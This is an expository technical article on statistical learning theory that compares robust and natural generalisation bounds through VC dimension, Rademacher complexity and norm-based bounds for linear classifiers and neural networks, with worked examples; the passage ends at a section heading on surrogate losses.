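# Can adversarial robustness give smaller generalisation bounds than natural accuracy?

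## Generalisation bounds and three ways to compare them

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Machine-learning methods build classifiers from training examples with known labels, and the classifiers then have to work on new inputs. A generalisation bound is a theorem that either limits how far a classifier's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data, or gives a number of training examples that is enough to reach a target error.

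Adversarial robustness holds the same classifiers to a stricter standard than natural accuracy. In the early 2010s researchers found that deliberately chosen changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, could make an otherwise accurate neural network mislabel it. A robust classifier keeps the correct label under every change of some specified kind. In practice such classifiers are harder to obtain and tend to generalise worse. Yet robustness could plausibly give smaller bounds. If a classifier's output has to stay constant around every data point, it cannot vary much between the points. This leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, which normally means a smaller bound. Whether this intuition holds depends on which two quantities one compares.

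### Training samples and the largest gap

The standard set-up starts from an unknown probability distribution over pairs (x, y). The input x is a list of d numbers, such as pixel values, and the label y is +1 or −1. A training sample consists of n pairs drawn independently from this distribution, and new examples come from the same distribution. The natural error of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a new example:

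N(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y].

Its training error N̂(h) is the fraction of the n training examples that it mislabels. The difference N(h) − N̂(h) is the generalisation gap.

For a single classifier fixed before anyone looks at the data, the gap between N̂(h) and N(h) shrinks as n grows, by the law of large numbers. The gap can be large when a learner uses the data to choose among many classifiers. For example, if 1,000 classifiers each label every possible input by independent coin flips, each has a natural error of about 1/2 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling all 10 training examples correctly. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 62%. A learner that picks such a classifier has a gap of about 1/2, although any particular classifier was very unlikely to have a gap that large.

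Learning theorists therefore fix a class H of candidate classifiers in advance (all linear classifiers, or all neural networks with a given architecture) and bound the largest gap over the whole class. This controls the most basic learning method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the classifier in H with the lowest training error. Suppose that on a given sample every classifier in H has a training error within g of its natural error. Write ĥ for the choice of ERM and h* for the classifier in H with the lowest natural error. Then

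N(ĥ) ≤ N̂(ĥ) + g ≤ N̂(h*) + g ≤ N(h*) + 2g.

The outer steps use the assumption about g. The middle step holds because ĥ minimises training error over the class, which includes h*. ERM therefore does at most 2g worse than the best classifier in the class.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives this derivation and separates two benefits of a small g. The first is a guarantee that the choice is nearly the best in the class. The second is that the training error itself becomes trustworthy, so if the class contains nothing good, the training error will probably be high. The distinction matters because a choice can be nearly the best in its class and still be useless.

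### Shattering, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

How large g must be depends on how flexibly the class can fit labels. A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, some classifier in the class produces it. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, written v here, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Threshold classifiers on a line give +1 to every point to the right of some threshold and −1 to the rest. They can label one point either way, but given two points, they can't give +1 to the left one and −1 to the right one, so v = 1. Straight lines in the plane can split three points (not all in a row) in all eight ways, but can't split any four points in all sixteen ways, so v = 3. Linear classifiers on d numbers have v = d + 1. The class of all classifiers on an infinite input space shatters every finite set of points, so its VC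 dimension is infinite.

If the VC dimension v is finite, on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to bring the largest gap below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. Here ε is the target error and δ is the probability of drawing an unrepresentative sample. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) restates the classical result that some learner succeeds on every distribution if and only if v is finite.

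The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of examples that the best learner needs to come within ε of the lowest error in the class H, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the realisable setting, some classifier in H has error zero, and about (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice. The agnostic setting drops that assumption, and the number rises to about (v + log(1/δ))/ε². At ε = 0.01 this is roughly a hundred times larger, which is one reason to check the setting before comparing two bounds.

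VC dimension ignores the data and, for neural networks, usually grows with the number of parameters. Rademacher complexity is a finer measure. Let F be the set of loss functions of the class, one for each classifier, with value 1 on the examples which that classifier mislabels and 0 on the rest. Write z₁, …, zₙ for the training examples and let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The empirical Rademacher complexity is

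Rad(F) = (1/n) · E[ sup over f in F of σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ) ],

where E averages over the signs and "sup" means the largest value over the class. The signs are pure noise. If some loss function in F can line up with nearly any pattern of noise, Rad(F) is large and a low training error is weak evidence. The standard theorem, in the form that Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use, applies to any losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

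N(h) ≤ N̂(h) + 2 Rad(F) + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The last term does not depend on the class. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 it is just under two percentage points, so in practice whether the bound is useful depends on Rad(F). Rad(F) is zero for a single classifier and 1/2 for a class that can label the sample in every possible way. In the second case the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous. Yin and colleagues also point out that, up to constants, Rademacher complexity limits the largest gap from below as well as from above, so the theorem is not inherently loose. The bound may still overstate the gap of the classifier that a learner picks.

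### Robust error and adversarial training

To define robustness one has to specify what an adversary may do. The perturbation set U(x) contains the inputs that an adversary may substitute for x when the classifier is in use. For images a common choice is every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small radius r. The robust error of h is the probability that at least one permitted substitute fools it:

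R(h) = P[ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ].

The robust training error R̂(h) is the fraction of training examples for which such a z exists, and the robust gap is R(h) − R̂(h). The training examples are clean, since the adversary acts only at test time. If U(x) contains only x, robust learning is the same as ordinary learning.

Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) picks the classifier in H with the lowest robust training error. It formalises adversarial training, the most successful practical defence. In adversarial training, a program repeatedly searches for damaging perturbations of the training inputs and adjusts the network to label the perturbed inputs correctly. This only approximates RERM, because the search may miss the worst perturbation and the program minimises a smooth substitute for the number of errors. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off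 between Robustness and Accuracy*, note that minimising the number of errors directly is NP-hard in general, even with no adversary.

The adversarial Rademacher complexity is the Rademacher complexity of the functions obtained by replacing each loss with its worst value over U(x). These worst-case losses still lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem above holds unchanged except that R replaces N. Any difference between the robust and the natural bound must therefore come from the complexity term.

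The difference can be large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten categories, Yin and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network with about 96% robust accuracy on the training images and 47% on the test images. That gap of 49 points is far wider than the gap in natural accuracy. With longer training, robust test performance may fall while the robust training loss keeps improving, which researchers call robust overfitting. These gaps were measured for particular networks and training methods, though, and a different learner might avoid them.

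A proper learner must output a member of H, as ERM and RERM do. An improper learner may output anything, such as a majority vote of several members of H, which need not itself belong to H. Requiring a learner to be proper does little harm in natural learning, because ERM is close to optimal, but it can make robust learning impossible. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper robust learner fails.

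### Robust error is never below natural error

Suppose that x always belongs to U(x), so that the adversary may leave the input alone. If h mislabels x, then it mislabels at least one point of U(x). Every natural mistake is therefore also a robust mistake, and

R(h) ≥ N(h)

for every classifier and every distribution. The same argument on the training sample gives R̂(h) ≥ N̂(h), and it follows that the lowest robust error in a class is at least the lowest natural error. The assumption about x does some work. Montasser's definitions require only that U(x) be non-empty, and an adversary who had to replace every input by some easier one could push robust error below natural error. No realistic attack looks like that.

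Zhang and colleagues call the difference between robust error and natural error the boundary error. It is the probability that h labels x correctly but gives some point within distance r of x the other label. They also built an example in which a classifier's robust error is entirely boundary error. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates in stripes of width r. The classifier that reproduces the stripes has natural error 0, but its robust error is 1 because every input lies within r of a stripe with the opposite label. The classifier that always answers +1 has a higher natural error, 1/2, but a lower robust error, also 1/2, because no perturbation can change its output.

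So robustness cannot make the error itself smaller, but it might shrink the gap between training error and true error, the number of examples needed, or an upper bound on natural error. The gap is the least intuitive of these. Both R(h) and R̂(h) lie above their natural counterparts, and the inequality doesn't determine which has risen more. For example, a classifier with 0% natural training error and 10% natural error has a gap of 10 percentage points. Another with 50% robust training error and 55% robust error has a gap of only 5 points, but its high robust error makes it a poor classifier.

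### Gaps, sample sizes and bounds on natural error

The most literal way to compare the bounds is to compare gaps, with the class H, the distribution and the sample size held fixed. The robust bound is smaller in this sense if the largest robust gap over H, or the complexity measure that controls it, is below the natural one. This comparison is over H as a whole, and the result depends on H and U. For linear classifiers under attacks that can shift every coordinate slightly, Yin and colleagues proved that the adversarial Rademacher complexity is never smaller than the natural one. For other pairs of H and U, it can be far smaller, as an extreme case below shows.

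A large gap over the class is bad for RERM, but a better learner may still need few examples. We can therefore compare the number of examples that the best possible learner, proper or improper, needs for low robust error with the number that the best learner needs for low natural error. The robust learner has a harder target, but in the realisable setting it faces fewer distributions. This is because a distribution is robustly realisable when some classifier in H has zero robust error on it, and such a classifier also has zero natural error.

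*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that robustness increases the worst-case number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. The worst case here is over distributions and perturbation sets. For a particular H and U, robust learning can need substantially fewer examples than standard learning, as Hanneke and Shaeiri remark, and for a particular distribution it can need more.

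The remaining comparison is between two bounds on natural error. One uses only the usual information, while the other also uses a fact about robustness, such as that a robust classifier exists or that the trained classifier is robust on the sample. The question is whether the extra fact makes the bound smaller. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor used robustness on the training data to derive guarantees about natural error. Montasser and colleagues, discussing this work, observe that such guarantees leave open whether robustness can be learned. Likewise, a theorem suggesting that robust learning is hard does not rule out a bound like Xu and Mannor's.

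The inequality between the two errors gives a simple link between the gap comparison and the natural-error comparison. Any upper limit on R(h) is also an upper limit on N(h). If g_rob and g_nat are the guaranteed gaps for the class, then

N(h) ≤ R̂(h) + g_rob and N(h) ≤ N̂(h) + g_nat

both hold, each with high probability. The robust route gives the better limit on natural error only if g_nat exceeds g_rob by more than R̂(h) − N̂(h), the extra training error that comes from counting robust mistakes. A smaller robust gap is therefore necessary for this particular route and often not sufficient. A classifier that fits its training data robustly has a chance of profiting from it. One that fits them only naturally does not.

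### When the perturbation set is the whole input space

In an extreme case, the robust problem is far easier than the natural one. Suppose H contains every classifier on an infinite input space, so v is infinite and no learner can guarantee low natural error on all distributions. Suppose also that the adversary can replace any input with any other, so U(x) is the whole space. Montasser uses this example to show that robust learning does not require finite VC dimension, and Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, make the same point for any class of infinite VC dimension.

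For any example, a classifier that uses both labels outputs the wrong one on some input, and the adversary can always move the example there. The classifier therefore makes a robust mistake on every example, whether in the training set or new, so its robust error is 1 and its robust gap is 0. Only the two constant classifiers can do better, so the learner only has to choose between them. If the data are robustly realisable, all examples have the same label with probability 1, and one example is enough to choose. Otherwise the learner has to estimate which label is more common. By a standard concentration inequality, about 2,400 examples are enough to come within 5 percentage points of the better constant with 95% probability, however complicated the inputs are. If the class contains no constant classifier, every member has robust error 1, so any classifier the learner outputs is as good as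 the best.

The infinite class of classifiers now produces only three robust loss functions, one that is always 1 and one for each constant classifier. Three functions cannot produce the four patterns needed to shatter two labelled examples, so the VC dimension of the robust losses is 1. A standard lemma about finite classes limits their Rademacher complexity to √(2 log 3 / n), which is below 0.05 at 1,000 examples. The natural Rademacher complexity stays at 1/2 on any sample of distinct inputs, however large, and the natural bound is vacuous. Robustness therefore does far better than natural accuracy in the comparisons of gaps and sample sizes.

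This small bound is worthless because it is relative to the best robust error in the class, which the adversary has made large. If the task is to tell cats from dogs and half the pictures show cats, the best robust error is 50%, so the bound guarantees only that the learner does almost as well as a coin flip. Using robust error to bound natural error doesn't help either, because that bound starts from a robust training error of about 50%.

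Milder perturbation sets can partly produce the same effect. As r grows, some classifiers make robust mistakes almost everywhere, on both the training sample and new data, and this alone shrinks their gaps. A report of a small robust gap or a low sample complexity should therefore also give the lowest robust error that the class can still reach. In the cats-and-dogs case, the training data give a good estimate of this error. Because the gap is small, a robust training error near 50% means that the robust error on new pictures is also near 50%.

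## Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers under attack

For linear classifiers, the adversary's best move has an exact formula, so we can compare the natural and robust complexities under a realistic attack. A linear classifier computes ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the d input numbers in x weighted by w, and predicts the sign of that sum. The margin of an example (x, y) is y⟨w, x⟩. It is positive when the classifier is right, and large when x is well on the correct side of the boundary.

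### The worst-case margin

Suppose the adversary may add to x any list of numbers z of size at most r. Size can mean the ℓ1 norm ‖z‖₁ (the sum of the absolute values of the entries), the ℓ2 norm ‖z‖₂ (the Euclidean length) or the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value). All three belong to the family ‖z‖ₛ = (Σ|zᵢ|^s)^(1/s) with s ≥ 1, where ℓ∞ is the limit as s → ∞. The earlier attack, which could change each pixel by at most r, is therefore an ℓ∞ attack of radius r.

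The perturbation changes the margin by y⟨w, z⟩. Under an ℓ∞ attack the adversary does the most damage by shifting each coordinate by the full r in the harmful direction. This costs r|wᵢ| at coordinate i and r‖w‖₁ in total. For a general ℓs attack, the largest possible loss is r times the dual norm of w, which is the ℓt norm with 1/s + 1/t = 1. The worst-case margin is therefore

min over ‖z‖ₛ ≤ r of y⟨w, x + z⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − r‖w‖ₜ.

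An attack of radius r subtracts r‖w‖ₜ from the margin y⟨w, x⟩ of every example, where ‖·‖ₜ is the dual of the attack's norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The classifier is robust at x exactly when y⟨w, x⟩/‖w‖ₜ is greater than r. For a correctly classified x, this ratio is the distance to the decision boundary in the attack's norm.

How much the attack lowers the margin depends on how the weights are spread. If a classifier of 784-pixel images gives every pixel the weight 1/28, then ‖w‖₂ = 1 but ‖w‖₁ = 28. An ℓ∞ attack with r = 0.1 therefore lowers each margin by 2.8, while an ℓ2 attack with the same r lowers it by only 0.1. If a single pixel has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, both attacks lower each margin by 0.1.

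Adversarial training of a linear classifier resembles regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training objective. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) contains a theorem to this effect, with the dual norm of w as the penalty.

### From margins to errors

Multiplying w by ten changes no predicted label, so limiting the size of the weights has no effect on the 0–1 loss, which only counts errors. The limit matters once the loss also depends on the size of the margin. The usual choice is the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to some γ > 0, and stays at 0 for larger margins. The ramp loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on the average ramp loss also bounds the error.

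Let M be the set of margin functions y⟨w, x⟩ for all weights with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, and let Mᵣ be the set of worst-case margin functions y⟨w, x⟩ − r‖w‖ₜ for the same weights. The slope of the ramp is at most 1/γ in size, and a standard result called the contraction inequality then limits the Rademacher complexity of the losses to 1/γ times that of the margins. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the class satisfies

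R(w) ≤ (average ramp loss of the worst-case training margins) + (2/γ) Rad(Mᵣ) + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The natural bound is the same, with M in place of Mᵣ. Bounds of this type can be informative even for classes of infinite VC dimension, so they are popular for classifiers with very many weights. Comparing the two bounds now means comparing Rad(M) with Rad(Mᵣ).

### The size of the extra term

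Yin and colleagues answered the question for ℓ∞ attacks. They proved that

max( Rad(M), c·rW d^(1−1/p)/√n ) ≤ Rad(Mᵣ) ≤ Rad(M) + rW d^(1−1/p)/√n,

where c is a constant between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the problem. Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh found similar upper bounds at the same time. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to any ℓs attack and made the constants explicit. Write D = max(d^(1−1/s−1/p), 1). Then

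max( Rad(M), rWD/(2√(2n)) ) ≤ Rad(Mᵣ) ≤ Rad(M) + rWD/(2√n).

The larger of two positive numbers is at least half their sum, so the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. Rad(Mᵣ) is never below Rad(M), and the attack adds a term that may grow with the number of input dimensions.

The table shows the extra term in Awasthi and colleagues' upper bound for d = 784, n = 1,000, r = 0.1 and W = 1.

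| | ℓ1 norm of w at most 1 | ℓ2 norm at most 1 | ℓ∞ norm at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack | 0.0016 | 0.044 | 1.24 |
| ℓ2 attack | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.044 |

The values 0.0016 and 0.044 differ by a factor of √784 = 28. For the ℓ∞ attack on ℓ2-bounded weights, the matching lower bound is 0.031, so a tighter proof couldn't remove the dimension factor. The upper bound of Yin and colleagues lacks the factor of 1/2, so it gives 0.089 in the same case.

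Whether 0.044 is large depends on Rad(M). For ℓ2-bounded weights, Rad(M) is at most WL/√n, where L is the root mean square Euclidean length of the inputs in the sample. If L = 10, this bound is 0.32, and the attack adds about 14% to it. The ratio of the extra term to the bound is r√d/(2L), where r√d is the Euclidean length of the largest ℓ∞ perturbation. This ratio grows with d if L stays fixed, for example because most input entries are zero, but it stays the same if added pixels are about as bright as the existing ones, because L then also grows like √d. Yin and colleagues call the dimension dependence unavoidable for p > 1. This is correct for the extra term, but the natural complexity often depends on dimension too, through L.

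### Why the complexity of the margins never falls

The lower bound has a short proof, which Awasthi and colleagues give. Let u be the average of σᵢyᵢxᵢ over the sample and v the average of the random signs σᵢ. Each supremum below runs over all w with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W. Inserting the formula for the worst-case margin into the definition of Rademacher complexity gives

(1) Rad(Mᵣ) = E sup [ ⟨w, u⟩ − rv‖w‖ₜ ].

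Flipping all the random signs at once does not change their distribution, but it turns u into −u and v into −v, so

(2) Rad(Mᵣ) = E sup [ −⟨w, u⟩ + rv‖w‖ₜ ].

If w is an allowed weight vector, so is −w, and both have the same norm. Replacing w by −w in (2) gives

(3) Rad(Mᵣ) = E sup [ ⟨w, u⟩ + rv‖w‖ₜ ].

Now average (1) and (3). A sum of two suprema is at least the supremum of the sum, and in the sum the terms with v cancel:

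Rad(Mᵣ) ≥ ½ E sup [ 2⟨w, u⟩ ] = E sup ⟨w, u⟩ = Rad(M).

Averaging (2) and (3) instead cancels the terms with u and leaves Rad(Mᵣ) ≥ E sup [ rv‖w‖ₜ ]. The best choice is w = 0 when v is negative and the allowed w with the largest dual norm, WD, when v is positive, so the right-hand side equals rWD · E|v|/2. Since v is the average of n random signs, E|v| lies between 1/√(2n) and 1/√n, which gives the second part of the lower bound. The upper bound follows from (3) because the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema.

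Yin and colleagues' published proof has a gap here. They replace the supremum in (1) with a closed formula that is exact only when rv is at most the absolute value of every coordinate of u. For example, with a single weight between −1 and 1, u = 0.1 and rv = 0.5, the supremum is 0 but their formula gives 0.4. The theorem still holds, because the sign-flipping argument proves both lower bounds without the formula.

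The argument depends on two features of the set-up, one of which is that the weight set is symmetric about zero. A one-dimensional example with r = 1/2 shows why this matters. If x always equals y, every example has margin w. When only weights between 0 and 1 are allowed, the natural margins range from 0 to 1 and the worst-case margins from 0 to 1/2. The complexity in this example is proportional to the width of the range, so the attack halves the complexity, but this is no gain because it also halves the best classifier's margin. When weights between −1 and 1 are allowed, the natural margins range from −1 to 1 and the worst-case margins from −3/2 to 1/2. Both ranges have width 2, so the complexity is unchanged. The attack moves the margins of classifiers with positive weights closer to zero, but it moves the margins of those with negative weights, which are wrong on every example, further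 below zero.

The other feature is that margins of −3/2 and −1 count as different, although both are misclassifications. The cancellation in the proof fails if a loss function clips the margins first.

### Which norm to penalise

The extra term does not depend on the dimension whenever 1/s + 1/p ≥ 1, because D then equals 1. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty on an ℓp norm with p between 1 and the dual exponent t. This range includes the usual ℓ2 penalty for ℓ2 attacks, but only the ℓ1 penalty for ℓ∞ attacks. Yin and colleagues drew the same conclusion about ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ1 penalty favours classifiers that put their weight on a few inputs.

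The comparison in the table is not quite fair because it fixes W = 1 for every norm, and the set of weights with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 is much smaller than the set with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. Suppose we need the classifier with 784 equal weights of 1/28. Its ℓ2 norm is 1, but its ℓ1 norm is 28, so we have to raise W to 28 to include it in an ℓ1-bounded class. The extra term for that class is then 28 × 0.0016, or 0.044 again, because W now contains the dimension factor. If the classifier we need uses a single pixel, W = 1 is enough for either class and the ℓ1 constraint keeps its full advantage.

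*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) compares the ℓ1 and ℓ2 bounds under ℓ∞ attacks. It assumes that some linear classifier labels the data robustly, and that the non-zero entries of its weights and of the inputs are all of order 1. When the weights and the inputs each have only k non-zero entries, the ℓ1 bound is of order (k√(log d) + rk)/√n and the ℓ2 bound is of order (k + r√(kd))/√n. Without an attack, the two differ only by a factor of √(log d). An attack adds a term that grows with √d to the ℓ2 bound, while the term it adds to the ℓ1 bound does not depend on d. When all the weights are non-zero but the inputs are sparse, the ℓ2 bound is smaller even under attack, so the attack norm alone does not determine the best penalty.

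A penalty can also come from the training algorithm. On data that a linear classifier can fit robustly, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that an idealised form of gradient descent approaches the direction of the robust solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. They then compared the two algorithms on synthetic data. With dense weights and dense inputs, the natural gaps were similar, but with few training examples the robust gap under ℓ∞ attacks was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent. Their bounds had implied roughly equal performance in this case, so the theory captured the relevant quantity but not the size of the effect. The difference disappears at the largest attack radius that allows a robust fit, because every version of the algorithm reaches the same classifier there.

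Exact error formulas are available in a more restricted setting. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) studied normally distributed inputs in the limit where n and d grow in a fixed ratio. They penalised the sum of |wᵢ|^a, tuned the strength of the penalty for each exponent a, and computed the robust error under ℓ∞ attacks. With as many examples as dimensions, the best exponent moves smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack radius increases, so at intermediate radii an exponent between the two beats both. The ℓ1 penalty has its clearest advantage over ℓ2 when data are scarce and perturbations are large, because its boundary error tends to zero as n/d does. This benefit is limited, since the natural error is close to 50% when there is almost no data.

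Vilucchio and colleagues also proved an upper bound for attacks measured in other norms, including norms that let the adversary change some features more than others. Its extra term is r/(2√n) times the largest dual norm in the weight set. When the adversary can change some features more than others, a penalty on the dual norm penalises large weights most heavily on the features that can change most.

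### Early experiments on handwritten digits

Yin and colleagues tested two predictions on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained ten-class linear classifiers, for which their upper bound has the same d^(1−1/p) factor. They used only 1,000 randomly chosen training images per run so that the gaps would be large enough to see. Training alternated between finding the worst ℓ∞ perturbations, which can be computed exactly for a linear classifier, and adjusting the weights to fit the perturbed images.

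In their first experiment, presented at a 2019 conference, Yin and colleagues trained the classifier with an ℓ1 penalty of strength 0, 0.001 or 0.002, ten times for each combination of penalty and attack radius. The robust gap shrank as the penalty increased. Their plots cover radii from 0 to 0.03 and show gaps of roughly 5 to 35 percentage points. However, a strong enough penalty shrinks any gap by preventing the classifier from fitting the training data.

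In the second experiment, Yin and colleagues dropped the penalty and varied the dimension. They enlarged each original image to d = 3,136 by replacing every pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. They also made a reduced version of each original image (d = 196) by merging each block of four pixels into one, whose value was the square root of the sum of their squares. Both operations preserve the Euclidean length of the image. For radii up to 0.015, the robust gap was larger in higher dimensions, as the theorem suggests.

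This design also makes the attack stronger relative to the pixel values, because each pixel in the enlarged images is half as bright while the adversary can still shift it by r. Consider a classifier that gives each of the four copies of a pixel half the original weight. Its ℓ2 norm and natural margins are the same as before, but its ℓ1 norm has doubled, so an attack of radius r on the enlarged images does exactly as much damage as an attack of radius 2r on the originals. The copies add no information about the digit. The experiment therefore illustrates the product r√d in the extra term, and doubling r on the original images could have produced much the same effect.

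### When the losses behave differently from the margins

Yin and colleagues read their theorem as evidence that the largest robust gap is at least as hard to control as the largest natural gap. This is right for margins, but it does not follow for classification errors. The contraction inequality shows only that the losses are no more complex than the margins divided by γ. The losses may be less complex than that, so a lower bound on Rad(Mᵣ) does not give a lower bound on the complexity of the robust losses.

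There is a counterexample in one dimension. Let x and w both lie between −1 and 1, and let r be greater than 1. The worst-case margin ywx − r|w| is at most |w|(1 − r), which is never positive, so the robust ramp loss is 1 for every classifier on every example. The Rademacher complexity of the robust losses and the robust generalisation gap are therefore both 0.

Meanwhile the complexity of the margins has gone up. If x always equals y and r = 3, the natural margins range from −1 to 1 and the worst-case margins from −4 to 0. The range is twice as wide, so the complexity doubles. All the additional variation lies below zero, where the ramp loss is flat. If one label in ten is flipped at random, the training error of a classifier with w > 0 typically differs from its natural error of 10% by about one percentage point at n = 1,000, while its robust gap is still exactly 0. As with the adversary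 who could replace any input by any other, the robust gap is smaller only because every classifier in the class is useless against the attack.

The theorem carries over to losses that keep increasing as a mistake gets worse, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. As long as no margin exceeds 1, this loss is a straight-line function of the margin, so its complexity equals that of the margins and an attack can't reduce it. For plain counts of robust errors, a separate result shows that attacks do not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers.

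Clipping can also reduce the robust gap in a class that contains a perfectly robust classifier. Suppose images have 784 pixels and each classifier uses a single pixel, with weight +1 or −1. The first pixel equals the label y, and each of the others is +0.1 or −0.1 at random. Under an ℓ∞ attack with r = 0.2, the classifier that gives the first pixel weight +1 has a worst-case margin of 0.8, so it never errs. The 1,566 classifiers that use the faint pixels make a robust error on every example, so their robust gap is 0. Without the attack, each of them errs on any given example with probability 1/2, and with 1,000 training examples the largest natural gap among them is about 5 percentage points. The attack lowers every margin by exactly 0.2, so the complexity of the margins is the same with and without it.

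The smaller gap has practical value here. With five training examples, about 49 of the worthless classifiers fit all the labels by luck, and ERM cannot distinguish them from the right one. RERM finds the right one from a single example. It doesn't need an adversary, because in this class a classifier withstands the attack exactly when its margin is above 0.2, so a learner that selected for large margins would make the same choice. Both methods rely on the informative pixel being bright. If a faint pixel determined the label and the first pixel were random, RERM would choose a classifier that uses the first pixel, with a natural error of 50%, over one that is always right on unperturbed images.

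## Norm-based bounds for neural networks under attack

A neural network with K layers computes

f(x) = A_K ρ( A_{K−1} ρ( … ρ(A₁x) … )),

where each Aᵢ is a matrix of weights and ρ, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers by zero. With K = 1 this is a linear classifier. With more layers there is generally no simple formula for the adversary's best move, and the proofs have to do without one.

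### The natural bound

The benchmark is a theorem by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. It measures the size of the weights instead of counting them. The spectral norm sᵢ of Aᵢ is the largest factor by which Aᵢ can lengthen a vector. The product P = s₁⋯s_K therefore limits how fast the network's output can change with its input. A second measure, bᵢ, adds up the Euclidean lengths of the rows of Aᵢ. Let

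T = ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

and let L again be the root mean square length of the training inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

N(f) ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( LPT/(γ√n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) ).

Õ omits constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the network's width m, which is the largest number of units in any layer. With more than two labels, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score.

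The proof uses covers to bound Rademacher complexity. A cover of a class at scale τ is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within τ of one of them on the training sample. A standard integral formula converts the logarithms of the covers' sizes into the bound, so smaller covers give a smaller bound.

To cover one layer, Bartlett and colleagues use a sampling argument due to Bernard Maurey. The argument is simplest for a matrix A whose entries' absolute values sum to a. Such a matrix is a weighted average of matrices with a single non-zero entry, equal to a or −a. If we draw k of these at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and average them, at least one possible average Ã has a Frobenius distance from A (the square root of the sum of squared differences) of at most a/√k. An m × m matrix has only 2m² candidates for each draw, so the logarithm of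 the number of possible averages is at most k log(2m²), which depends on the width m only logarithmically.

The proof then handles the layers one at a time. Once it has replaced the matrices of the earlier layers, the inputs to the next layer are a fixed list of vectors, and the proof covers the set of outputs that layer can produce from them. An error in layer i grows by a factor of at most sᵢ₊₁⋯s_K on its way to the output. The exponents in T come from dividing the permitted error among the layers so that the overall cover is as small as possible.

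### Why the worst-case input breaks the argument

The adversary chooses a perturbation after seeing the whole network, so the inputs to a layer are no longer fixed under attack. Even the input to the first layer depends on the weights of the last layer.

A network with two hidden units shows how abrupt this dependence can be. Let x be a single number and f(x) = −ρ(x) − 0.9ρ(−x), and consider the example x = 0 with label +1 and attack radius r = 1. The lowest margin is f(1) = −1, so the adversary moves the input to 1 and the hidden units output (1, 0). Swapping the two output weights changes each by only 0.1, but the adversary then moves the input to −1 and the hidden units output (0, 1), even though the first layer is the same. A cover built for the first list of hidden outputs therefore need not work for the second.

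The other standard method, which bounds the Rademacher complexity of a K-layer network using that of its first K − 1 layers, fails for the same reason. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that the worst input for the shorter network is generally not the worst input for the full one.

### A lower bound with a √d term

The complexity of the worst-case margins is easier to bound from below, because networks can imitate linear classifiers. Yin and colleagues consider all ReLU networks of a given shape whose spectral norms have a product of at most P. For ℓ∞ attacks of radius r, they proved that the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case margins is at least

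cP (L + r√d)/√n

for some constant c > 0.

The proof builds any linear function from two hidden units, using ⟨w, x⟩ = ρ(⟨w, x⟩) − ρ(−⟨w, x⟩). The two layers needed have spectral norms √2‖w‖₂ and √2, so the class contains every linear classifier with ‖w‖₂ ≤ P/2. A class is at least as complex as any class it contains, so the linear theorem gives both terms of the lower bound.

Yin and colleagues contrast the √d in their lower bound with the natural bound, where d appears explicitly only in a logarithm. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the natural bound also limits the row lengths bᵢ, which their lower bound does not, and because L often grows like √d, as in the linear case. Like the linear theorem, the result concerns margins and doesn't rule out a small gap in robust error.

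### Surrogate losses

The first upper bounds for networks avoided the worst-case input by replacing the true worst-case loss with a surrogate loss, a function that is easier to work with.

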